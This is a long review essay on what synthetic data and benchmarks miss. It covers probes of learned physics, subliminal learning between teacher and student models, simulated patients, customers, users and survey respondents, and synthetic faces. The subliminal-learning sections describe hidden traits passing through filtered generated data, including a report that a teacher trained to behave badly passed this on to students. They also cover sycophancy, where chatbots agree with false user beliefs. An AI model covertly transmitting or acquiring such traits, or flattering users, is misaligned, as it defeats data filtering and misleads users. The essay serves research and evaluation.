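|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

An ordinary network can therefore learn the force with the right inputs. But a developer who chose between these two models by prediction error would have picked the one that fits ellipses. The fix also relies on every star in this simulation having the same mass. If the masses differed, as they did in the original experiment, two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls.

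Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object more directly in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning destroyed the physics it was supposed to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a weighted sum of its internal activity to the known forces. On 50 test sets outside the training range, this weighted sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network's own force predictions after full fine-tuning. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

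They trace the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Training on it weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. The frozen readout was also imperfect, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus. The formula derived from it contained 1/r² plus a remainder that the team could not explain, so they call it "still an approximation".

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. With the networks frozen, readouts of the supernova's energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to estimate the energy during the test.

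These results give good reason to doubt that the orbit model contained no information about force. They matter less to developers who want to build on the model, because they usually fine-tune it and have little use for physics that disappears during fine-tuning. More varied fine-tuning data might preserve that physics.

A frozen readout also has a weakness, because information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that, in six untrained networks, functions of the internal activity correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. These functions were more flexible than a weighted sum, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.91 for force. Still, an untrained network would be a tougher control for the orbit readout than the raw coordinates, which gave a correlation of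 0.45.

The pendulum researchers then tested whether the trained networks used the information they contained. They found an energy-like quantity that each network's own predictions nearly conserved, and corrected its small drift as the network predicted further ahead. This improved predictions over 50 steps in every network trained on a frictionless pendulum, while random corrections of the same size usually made them worse. The intervention is better evidence than a correlation because changing the quantity changed the predictions in the expected direction.

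The dispute isn't settled. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) is closer to the view of Vafa and colleagues, concluding that current training objectives for models of this kind fail to capture the true dynamics of an environment.

### Traits that pass through generated data

The model in the orbit experiments failed to learn something that was in its data, but a model can also learn something that nobody can find in the data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. A teacher model generates training data, and a student model trained on it picks up a trait of the teacher's that the data never mentions. In their experiment, a cat-obsessed model passed on its obsession through number sequences.

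*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) gives an example from that work. After training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also reported that a teacher trained to behave badly passed this on through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

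Few developers train on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded those scoring 0.95 or below and any containing words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 200 times each.

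Student models with a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than those with a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and two or three points for elephants and wolves. The 3.6-point difference for owls was not statistically significant.

The team next had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, and its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so mentioning dolphins alone can't explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked the paraphrases for faithfulness and that they can't rule out slight differences in meaning.

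Paraphrasing is close to what developers do when they rewrite web pages for training. But the teacher and student here were copies of the same model, whereas Niklaus and colleagues trained new models from scratch on their rewritten pages. The paraphrase result therefore applies more directly to a developer who fine-tunes a model on its own output.

### What a maths score leaves out

To judge whether an ordinary benchmark would reveal such a trait, researchers need to measure both the score and the trait in the same student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) did this with GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. Teacher models with a preference for a particular animal wrote solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer and didn't mention the animal.

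The clearest case is Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Training on the biased solutions raised its maths score by 23.9 points. It also raised the probability that the model named the teacher's animal by 13.3 points, averaged over the animals and the course of training. Solutions from a neutral teacher raised the maths score by 29.3 points and barely changed the probability of naming the animal. A developer who had only the biased data would have seen a large gain on the maths score and no sign of a problem.

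The other four models acquired much weaker preferences, averaging about one point or less. Across all five, maths scores rose by an average of 23.0 points with biased teachers and 25.2 with neutral ones, a difference well within the uncertainty.

The maths score can also miss a trait that is obvious in the data. The team trained a small Qwen model on solutions written in French, then tested it in English. Its maths score rose from 29.3 to 59.1 percent, but averaged over training, it answered 74.6 percent of ordinary English questions in French, up from 5.5 percent. GSM8K checks only the final number, which is the same in both languages. The teacher was an OpenAI model, so a visible habit passed easily between model families.

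The student's preference for an animal sometimes rose sharply during training and then fell back, so a single test at the end could miss the rise. Preferences also drifted when the teacher was neutral, especially for animals that the model already named often, so a rise is meaningful only in comparison with a student of a neutral teacher.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They penalised the student early in training for moving away from the original model, then gradually relaxed the penalty. This cut the average rise in animal preference from 3.3 to 0.9 points and reduced the average maths gain by less than one point.

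### How far the effect extends

The main challenge to these findings concerns the training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to those weights. The width of the matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the change to the weights can be.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect depends heavily on the LoRA rank. In a Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect for any animal.

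The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The researchers trained one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, and in 0.9 percent when tested with Qwen's usual prompt.

This makes subliminal learning look much less like a general property of synthetic data. But an evaluator who used the wrong prompt would have found nothing wrong with that student, which makes the effect harder to test for. The effect also matters even if it is an artifact of LoRA, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models.

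The LoRA explanation is also untested where the effect is most consistent. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method. Gisler and colleagues used the same service for their paraphrases. Yanagisawa and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results fit the explanation but can't test it.

Evidence that hidden traits pass between different model families is limited. According to Yanagisawa and colleagues, reliable transfer has been demonstrated only between models that started from the same weights. Gisler and colleagues cite one report of transfer between different models through ordinary text, but hints of the trait remained in that text after filtering, so the models trained on it may have learned from those hints. The evidence on dangerous traits is mixed. Cloud and colleagues reported that bad behaviour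 passed between models, but Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce this in the models they studied.

### Searching the data for the cause

A program might find the training examples that cause a trait even when readers can't see the trait in the data. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* using data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

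The methods use gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. If fitting a number sequence would change the parameters in much the same way as fitting the answer "dog" to a question about favourite animals, the sequence gets a high score, even though it contains nothing about dogs.

The team tested three such methods on three models, using three animals for each model. In one Qwen model, the best method worked well for dogs. Training on the 30 percent of sequences with the highest scores reproduced the full effect, and training on those with the lowest scores lowered the preference below its original level. For elephants in the same model, the scores were much less useful. In Olmo 3, scores for whole sequences were almost useless except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

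Scoring individual tokens worked better, probably because only a few tokens in each sequence carry the trait. The most successful approach was to find places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But this requires building several alternative teachers, which a developer who buys or downloads a dataset usually can't do.

Even a reliable attribution method could trace a trait to its source only if the developer already suspected the trait, because the calculation starts from an example of the unwanted behaviour, such as the answer "dog".

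### How often this happens in ordinary training

Each of these experiments found something that an average score had not shown, but in each the researchers knew in advance what to look for. Vafa and colleagues chose to test for Newton's law and the Othello board. The frozen readouts required a list of true forces, and the animal tests required the name of the animal. The control benchmarks that exposed shallow generalisation require less advance knowledge, but they wouldn't detect a model's preference for dolphins.

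The researchers also chose settings that made an effect easy to see. They told the teacher models to fill their answers with love for an animal, then trained the student models on little besides those answers. A developer's generator has no such instruction, and its output is usually mixed with other data. The experiments therefore show that these failures are possible but do not measure how common they are.

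Estimating that would require a sample of real training runs, with the developers' usual generators, data mixtures and fine-tuning methods. An ordinary generator has no neutral version to compare it with, so the researchers could train two copies of each model on data for the same task from two different generators. Before training, they would measure a fixed list of behaviours in both generators. If models pick up traits from their generators, each copy should move towards its own generator more than towards the other. The researchers would need to test the copies at several points during training, with the system prompts that users will get.

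With 50 behaviours and the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would appear to shift by chance in each comparison even if nothing had been passed on, so the researchers would have to repeat the training and count only the shifts that recurred. To test for learned laws, they could run both a frozen readout and a few-example probe on models already in scientific use, with untrained networks as controls.

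A modest sample can be enough. If none of 60 randomly chosen runs showed a repeatable shift, and the tests were sensitive enough to catch one, the true rate of such shifts would probably be below 5 percent.

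## Simulated people compared with real people

Language models now play customers, patients and survey respondents. Researchers can check these simulated people more directly than most other synthetic data by replacing them with real people and keeping the task and scoring the same. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the replacement caused the change.

The real people in these studies are usually paid volunteers acting out a scenario, so the check has limits. Someone pretending to have a headache isn't frightened by it and may describe it less carefully than a real patient would.

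Most of the studies use simulated people to test chatbots or to stand in for survey respondents, and few use them to train models. Their findings about how simulated people behave also apply to training, because a developer who trains on simulated conversations is using the same kind of text. But the size of the error doesn't carry over. If a test makes a chatbot look 14 points too good, training on the same conversations wouldn't necessarily make the chatbot 14 points worse. In the Hugging Face experiment, pages full of wrong equations made good training data.

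### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what condition they might have. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

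The team then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

When researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

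Much of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. When talking with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69 percent of the time, apparently because people left out symptoms. The team read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. One participant, playing someone with a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and the model advised lying down in a dark room. Another participant described the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model recommended emergency care.

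People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7 percent were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Neither of the usual tests would have predicted these results. The team selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right. Some of the exam scores are rough because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered the brain bleed. The team could therefore have missed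 a weak correlation, but rough scores can't explain gaps of more than 60 points.

In the other test, the team replaced the participants with simulated patients. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the human participants did.

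The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right response either every time or never. Their scores weakly predicted how often people chose the right response, with slopes of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between scenarios were as large for people as for simulated patients. Because nearly all the simulated scores were 0 or 100 percent, a slope of 0.33 means that people scored roughly 33 percentage points higher on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios people would find hard.

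The models in this study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the team collected the data between August and October 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too. There is some reason for optimism, because a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, would avoid many of the failures. A developer would still need to test with people again to confirm the improvement.

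### Real questions from doctors

Exam scores can still be a good guide when the people asking are experts. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models with AI tools made for doctors in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. In June 2026 they published an updated comparison in *Nature Medicine*, testing GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against the specialised tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

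CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes the three stages of the comparison. The systems answered 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers against doctors' criteria. They then answered 100 queries that practising physicians had typed into a language model during their work. Twelve clinicians rated those answers without knowing which system had written them.

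The general-purpose models outperformed the specialised tools at every stage. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4 percent on the exam questions, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0 percent and the specialised tools about 62. On the real queries, the clinicians rated the specialised tools about the same as the AI summaries in Google Search.

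A hospital that chose between the two kinds of product by exam score would have made the choice that the clinicians' ratings supported. This suggests that benchmarks have some value outside their own format. The evidence is modest because, with only five systems, a random ranking would put the three general models on top one time in ten. The physicians had also originally sent their queries to a general-purpose model, so the sample may favour questions that such models handle well. One reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in the design, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, but the journal later published the paper.

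The results don't contradict those of Bean and colleagues, because doctors know which details matter and can judge an answer, and no patient in this study had to act on one. The real queries are an external check on the models' answers, but not on what the public does with those answers.

### Simulated customers and an index of realism

Developers often test customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference it makes to use simulated customers instead of real people. The study uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent must handle requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using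 GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

They combined the comparison into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four describe the customer's behaviour: communication style, how information comes out, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each measured habit, such as politeness, the similarity between a simulator and people is

100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

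GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs. That gives a similarity of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0 percent of people's messages but 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of about 7.

Another part of the index compares outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each group, and averaged the gaps. The last part compares ratings of the agent from a survey given after each conversation.

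The team collected three separate batches of human conversations so they could also score people against other people. People scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Part of the index | People | Best simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
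| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |

Style alone accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 points between 92.7 and 76.0. Some of the measured habits, such as using dashes, probably have little effect on whether an agent can change a flight. The overall index therefore understates how useful this simulator is to a developer who only wants the success rate, and overstates how useful it is to one who wants realistic customer ratings.

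The success rates are more worrying for most of the other simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, and most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode in fragments, couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three turns, wrote in full sentences and thanked the agent. An agent trained with customers like this would get little practice with vague or annoyed people.

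However, the success rate is an unreliable measure. It is based on an automatic check of the final state of the company's database. People judged that 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap between simulated customers and real people is still informative because the same check was used for both, but neither group's success rate is a good estimate of how often customers get what they came for.

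Language models weren't a good substitute for customers' opinions either. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55 percent of the scale's range, but its ratings of whether the agent had finished the task were slightly lower.

To test whether better instructions would help, the team told GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But its messages expressed too much uncertainty and used even more dashes, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The team tried only one prompt, so a better one may exist.

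The human side of the study has two weaknesses. First, the team kept only the human conversations that passed screening by GPT-5, which in a check rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had judged good. If it tended to reject the clumsiest customers, those who remained were easier to serve than ordinary people, and the true gap is larger. Second, people talked to only one agent, so the study can show that simulated customers make that agent look too good, but not whether testing with them would favor the worse of two agents, which is often what a developer needs to know.

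### Whether simulated users react as people do

Simulated users also differ from real ones in ordinary chatbot conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations in 16 fields, from travel planning to mental health, with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompt-based simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about their circumstances, express more joy and give more positive feedback.

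A simulator could match all these averages and still react wrongly to what a chatbot does. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) tested this with some of the newest models. Huang took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated, then had simulators write the user's next message. Another model judged whether each message pushed back, for example by disputing the chatbot's answer. The table gives the percentage of messages that pushed back.

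| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the chatbot challenged them as when it didn't. Users simulated by GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often in both cases. Those simulated by Sonnet and Opus pushed back more often after a challenge, but they pushed back far too often either way. The Sonnet and Opus results are less certain because they come from only about 200 conversations each.

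Whether the chatbot was right affected GPT-6 Luna's simulated users more than it affected real users. The simulated users disputed 58 percent of the chatbot's endorsements when a judge considered the endorsed opinion false, and 16 percent when the judge considered it true. Real users disputed 12 and 7 percent, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator playing that user explained why it was wrong.

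This is a problem for tests of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user believes. Such a test requires a user who holds on to a false belief, and this simulator often produces users who give it up. Training a chatbot on its conversations would raise the same problem, because they would include too few stubborn users who are wrong.

The result for GPT-6 Luna depends partly on what counts as pushback. When challenged, it often wrote that it had meant something else, and about half of those messages looked like disguised insistence. Counting that half as pushback makes its reaction more realistic, though still weaker than that of real users. Counting all of them would remove the difference. The judge was also a GPT model, and Huang had no people label the messages under the study's own definition. Huang also cites contrary work by Kirk and colleagues, in which people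 and their simulated counterparts responded to changes in similar ways. Even so, the simulators in the table differ enough that developers have to check each one separately.

### Training on synthetic and real replies

All these studies used simulated people as a test. Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes an attempt to use them for training. For a Stanford project called HumanLM, the two researchers spent about a month trying to train a model to reply to Reddit posts as real users do, using replies written by a language model.

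The synthetic replies varied noticeably less than the real ones. One post was about whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. Given a simple prompt, the model wrote a balanced answer. Given a more careful prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the post, analysed why Reddit had become so political, or objected that many people can't ignore politics.

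The researchers then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement-learning method and computing power for both. The reward was BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning a model's reply is to the reference reply for the same post. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic data and barely moved for the model trained on real data. The researchers published these results as curves, without giving the scores.

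A developer who looked only at the synthetic curve would have concluded that the training worked. To explain the difference, Wu and Khatua used a third model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate how predictable each reply was. The synthetic replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own output, even though they came from another company's model, GPT-4o-mini. Real replies were less predictable and much more varied. Training on synthetic replies may therefore have rewarded the trained model for writing like other language models, which it could nearly do already.

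That account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. Each model had a different kind of reply as its target, so the two curves measure different things. A decisive test would score both models on the same unseen real replies. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether synthetic training helped a little with real users or made the model worse. Wu and Khatua say only that the failure would "likely" extend to new posts.

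A flat curve on real data is also partly to be expected. Suppose a post attracts ten very different replies and the reference is one of them. Even a perfect simulator, which produced each kind of reply as often as people do, would usually write one of the other nine and get a low reward. The flat curve may reflect how varied people are as well as how little the model learned. The experiment does show that a rising score on synthetic replies is poor evidence of progress, but not that real replies are better training data, since the model trained on them hardly improved by this measure.

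The project then trained its simulators on real data. One of the released models, HumanLM-opinion, later scored 46.9 on the index of Zhou and colleagues, the lowest of the 16 simulators in their main comparison. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model was built to express opinions but had to play someone who needed to change a flight. Still, the score suggests that training on real data doesn't produce a generally realistic simulator either.

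### A simulator trained on real conversations

Real data can help a simulator a great deal when its task is close to its training. The best evidence comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned a benchmark into conversations with people. Participants answered 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

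The models' scores when working alone were a poor guide to how well people did with them. In the usual test format, where a model has to reply with a single letter, its score differed from the accuracy of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when both worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 when people used them. People often left out part of a question when they typed it in, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, but they also caught some of Llama's mistakes.

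These chatbots clearly helped, unlike those in the medical study. When volunteers first tried a question alone and then talked to a chatbot, they corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed only 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. The results may have differed because a multiple-choice question is easier to pass on to a chatbot than a set of symptoms.

Chang and colleagues then built a simulator from GPT-4o and fine-tuned it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. They tested it on the other 159 by comparing its accuracy on each question with people's accuracy. The table gives the correlations.

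| Method of predicting people's accuracy | With GPT-4o | With Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| No simulator (the model answers freely alone) | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulator rarely made the mistakes that people make and greatly overestimated people's accuracy. Fine-tuning clearly improved it, which is evidence against the view that language models can't imitate users.

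In the last row, the simulator without fine-tuning predicted people's results less accurately than asking the model the question directly. After fine-tuning, it was better than direct questioning for GPT-4o but only slightly better for Llama. A developer would have to decide whether that improvement justified collecting thousands of real conversations first.

The 159 test questions also came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and the same pool of volunteers answered them on the same website, so the improvement may not extend to other people or tasks.

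### Simulated survey respondents

Companies also sell access to simulated survey respondents, which are much cheaper than real ones. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person, such as a 60-year-old retired nurse in Ohio, and asks it the survey questions. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well this works.

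The average answers of simulated and real people often agree. In an early study, Argyle and colleagues gave a model demographic descriptions and reproduced the distribution of answers to questions from the American National Election Studies. Agreement is worse for populations and topics that are rare in the training data. The training data may also include published results of similar polls, in which case a model can give the right average without capturing anything about the people who answered.

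Simulated respondents fail most consistently at reproducing the variation between people. They give too few extreme answers, so a sharply divided group can appear uniformly lukewarm. They can also get the relationships between answers wrong. In one study in the review, simulated respondents were willing to share nearly everything they believed, whereas belief and sharing were only moderately linked in real people.

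A correct average can also hide errors about groups. Suppose a town has equal numbers of homeowners and renters, and 80 percent of the homeowners but 40 percent of the renters would accept a new electricity tariff. A simulation that predicts 60 percent for both groups is exactly right for the town but off by 20 points for each group. Kutzner and colleagues expect such errors to be larger for older people, people on low incomes and speakers of less common languages, who wrote less of the training text. They also point out that models trained to be helpful are bad at playing someone who doesn't understand an offer or can't manage the paperwork, so they may overestimate how many people will accept the offer.

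Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four language models a questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon and compared the answers with those of 248 people. According to a standard theory, people have a stronger intention to buy when they find such a technology useful and easy to use. The table gives the path coefficients, which describe how strongly each belief is linked to the intention to buy when the other belief stays the same.

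| Respondents | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

For people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, while for every model usefulness mattered more. A shop that relied on the simulated answers would have worked on usefulness when ease of use mattered more to people. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are valid by comparison with people's, and every coefficient is positive and statistically significant. But with 500 responses from each model, even a weak link can be statistically significant, so agreement on significance is little evidence of validity. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

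Kutzner and colleagues propose a stricter way to validate simulated respondents. Their main criterion is whether the simulation predicts what people do, because people often don't do what they tell a survey they will. When a prediction fails, four further checks help researchers find out why by comparing simulated and real people on the averages, the spread of answers, the effects of wording and question order, and the relationships between answers. If the purpose is to predict the effect of a change, such as a new price, researchers must also check that the change affects simulated and real people alike. They should report every result separately for groups they chose in advance.

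A simulation can fail by being more consistent than real people. In one experiment, people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The correlation between the two answers was about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. A simulated respondent that gave the same answers in either order would not reproduce this effect, so it would be useless for testing the wording of a questionnaire.

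The amount of evidence required depends on the use. Simulated people are adequate for trying out ideas and checking questions if their averages, spread and reactions to wording fall within the human range for each relevant group. Predicting how people will respond to a policy requires evidence about their behaviour. For example, a supplier that wanted to move electric-car charging to hours with plenty of renewable power would compare the simulated drivers' charging times with real electricity meter readings. It would compare households with and without a private charger separately, since drivers who depend on public chargers may be unable to change when they charge.

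Several members of the team work for Artificial Societies, a company in this business, but their standard is more demanding than the one most studies in the field now use. The standard is still a proposal. To the team's knowledge, researchers have compared simulated respondents with real behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games, and people's choices in such games are only moderately related to what they do elsewhere.

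## Harms found by case studies and interviews

Case studies and interviews can uncover problems that comparisons with real people miss because researchers didn't know to look for them. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, describe problems that emerged while one of them was using synthetic faces for a good purpose.

### Generated faces in a facial recognition test

Companies that sell facial recognition often advertise an accuracy of 97 percent or more, but they tend to measure it under ideal conditions, while police may use the same software on blurry surveillance footage. One of the two authors had helped build a more realistic test, partly to keep unfounded claims about the technology out of criminal cases.

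The first version used CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of celebrity photographs from the web. For each target, the evaluators assembled a line-up of similar faces, degraded the target's photograph step by step, and recorded how often the software still picked the right person.

They also wanted to test kinds of faces that the software's training data lacked, so they used a commercial generator from Synthesis AI that lets the user set age, race, hair, pose and lighting. In an early trial they told it to randomise race. The resulting dataset was balanced by gender and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the faces were white. The generator lacked options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

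Whitney and Norman warn of "diversity-washing", which means answering a fair criticism of a dataset only superficially. One of their examples is FaceSynthetics, Microsoft's collection of 3D characters. Its 100,000 faces derive from scans of 511 real people. Only 30 of those people were Black men, and several other groups had even fewer. Changing the hair, expression and clothing can produce thousands of different images, but it adds no information about how Black men's faces vary beyond those 30.

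The two authors document what these collections contained but infer the harm. They don't compare any system's error rates on real and generated faces from the same groups. They also give no counts for the Synthesis AI dataset, and their account covers one version of one product.

A test without Black women can't show that a system works for them. But the claim that a system trained on FaceSynthetics would serve Black men badly needs an experiment, because thirty scans might be enough to teach a model where the eyes are but not how to tell two similar men apart.

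### Consent and the origin of data

Whitney and Norman also argue that synthetic data can bypass consent. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, does much of the privacy enforcement. When companies have collected data deceptively, the FTC has used settlements to make them delete the data and the models trained on it, and losing a model can hurt a company far more than a small fine.

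Synthetic data makes this penalty harder to apply. If a developer generates faces from improperly collected photographs, investigators have to trace the new images back through the generator to those photographs. The people in CASIA-WebFace never gave informed consent, so every degraded copy of their photographs has the same problem.

The claim that developers could escape enforcement this way rests on a hypothetical. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid trained a facial recognition system on shop footage of customers without their consent, and the biased system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. Whitney and Norman ask what would have happened if Rite Aid had used synthetic faces instead. The FTC could still have acted against unfair use of the system, as it did in the real case, but only after the system had harmed people. Whitney and Norman give no example of a company that avoided a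 penalty by using synthetic data.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of the motive. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that the company had to delete customer feedback after 30 days, but that "the synthetic version does not have those same encumbrances". Keeping a synthetic version instead can improve privacy, but it bypasses the customers' rights if that version still reveals something about them, which someone would have to test.

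### What practitioners told interviewers

Kapania and colleagues conducted 29 interviews, 19 of them with practitioners, between May and August 2024. The participants came from 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners used synthetic data mostly for practical reasons. A security expert testing a system by hand could take up to 45 minutes to produce one sample. At one company, dozens of teams tested models every week, far more than human raters could keep up with. Another practitioner was building a test for hate speech and wanted to correct public datasets that overrepresented some identity groups.

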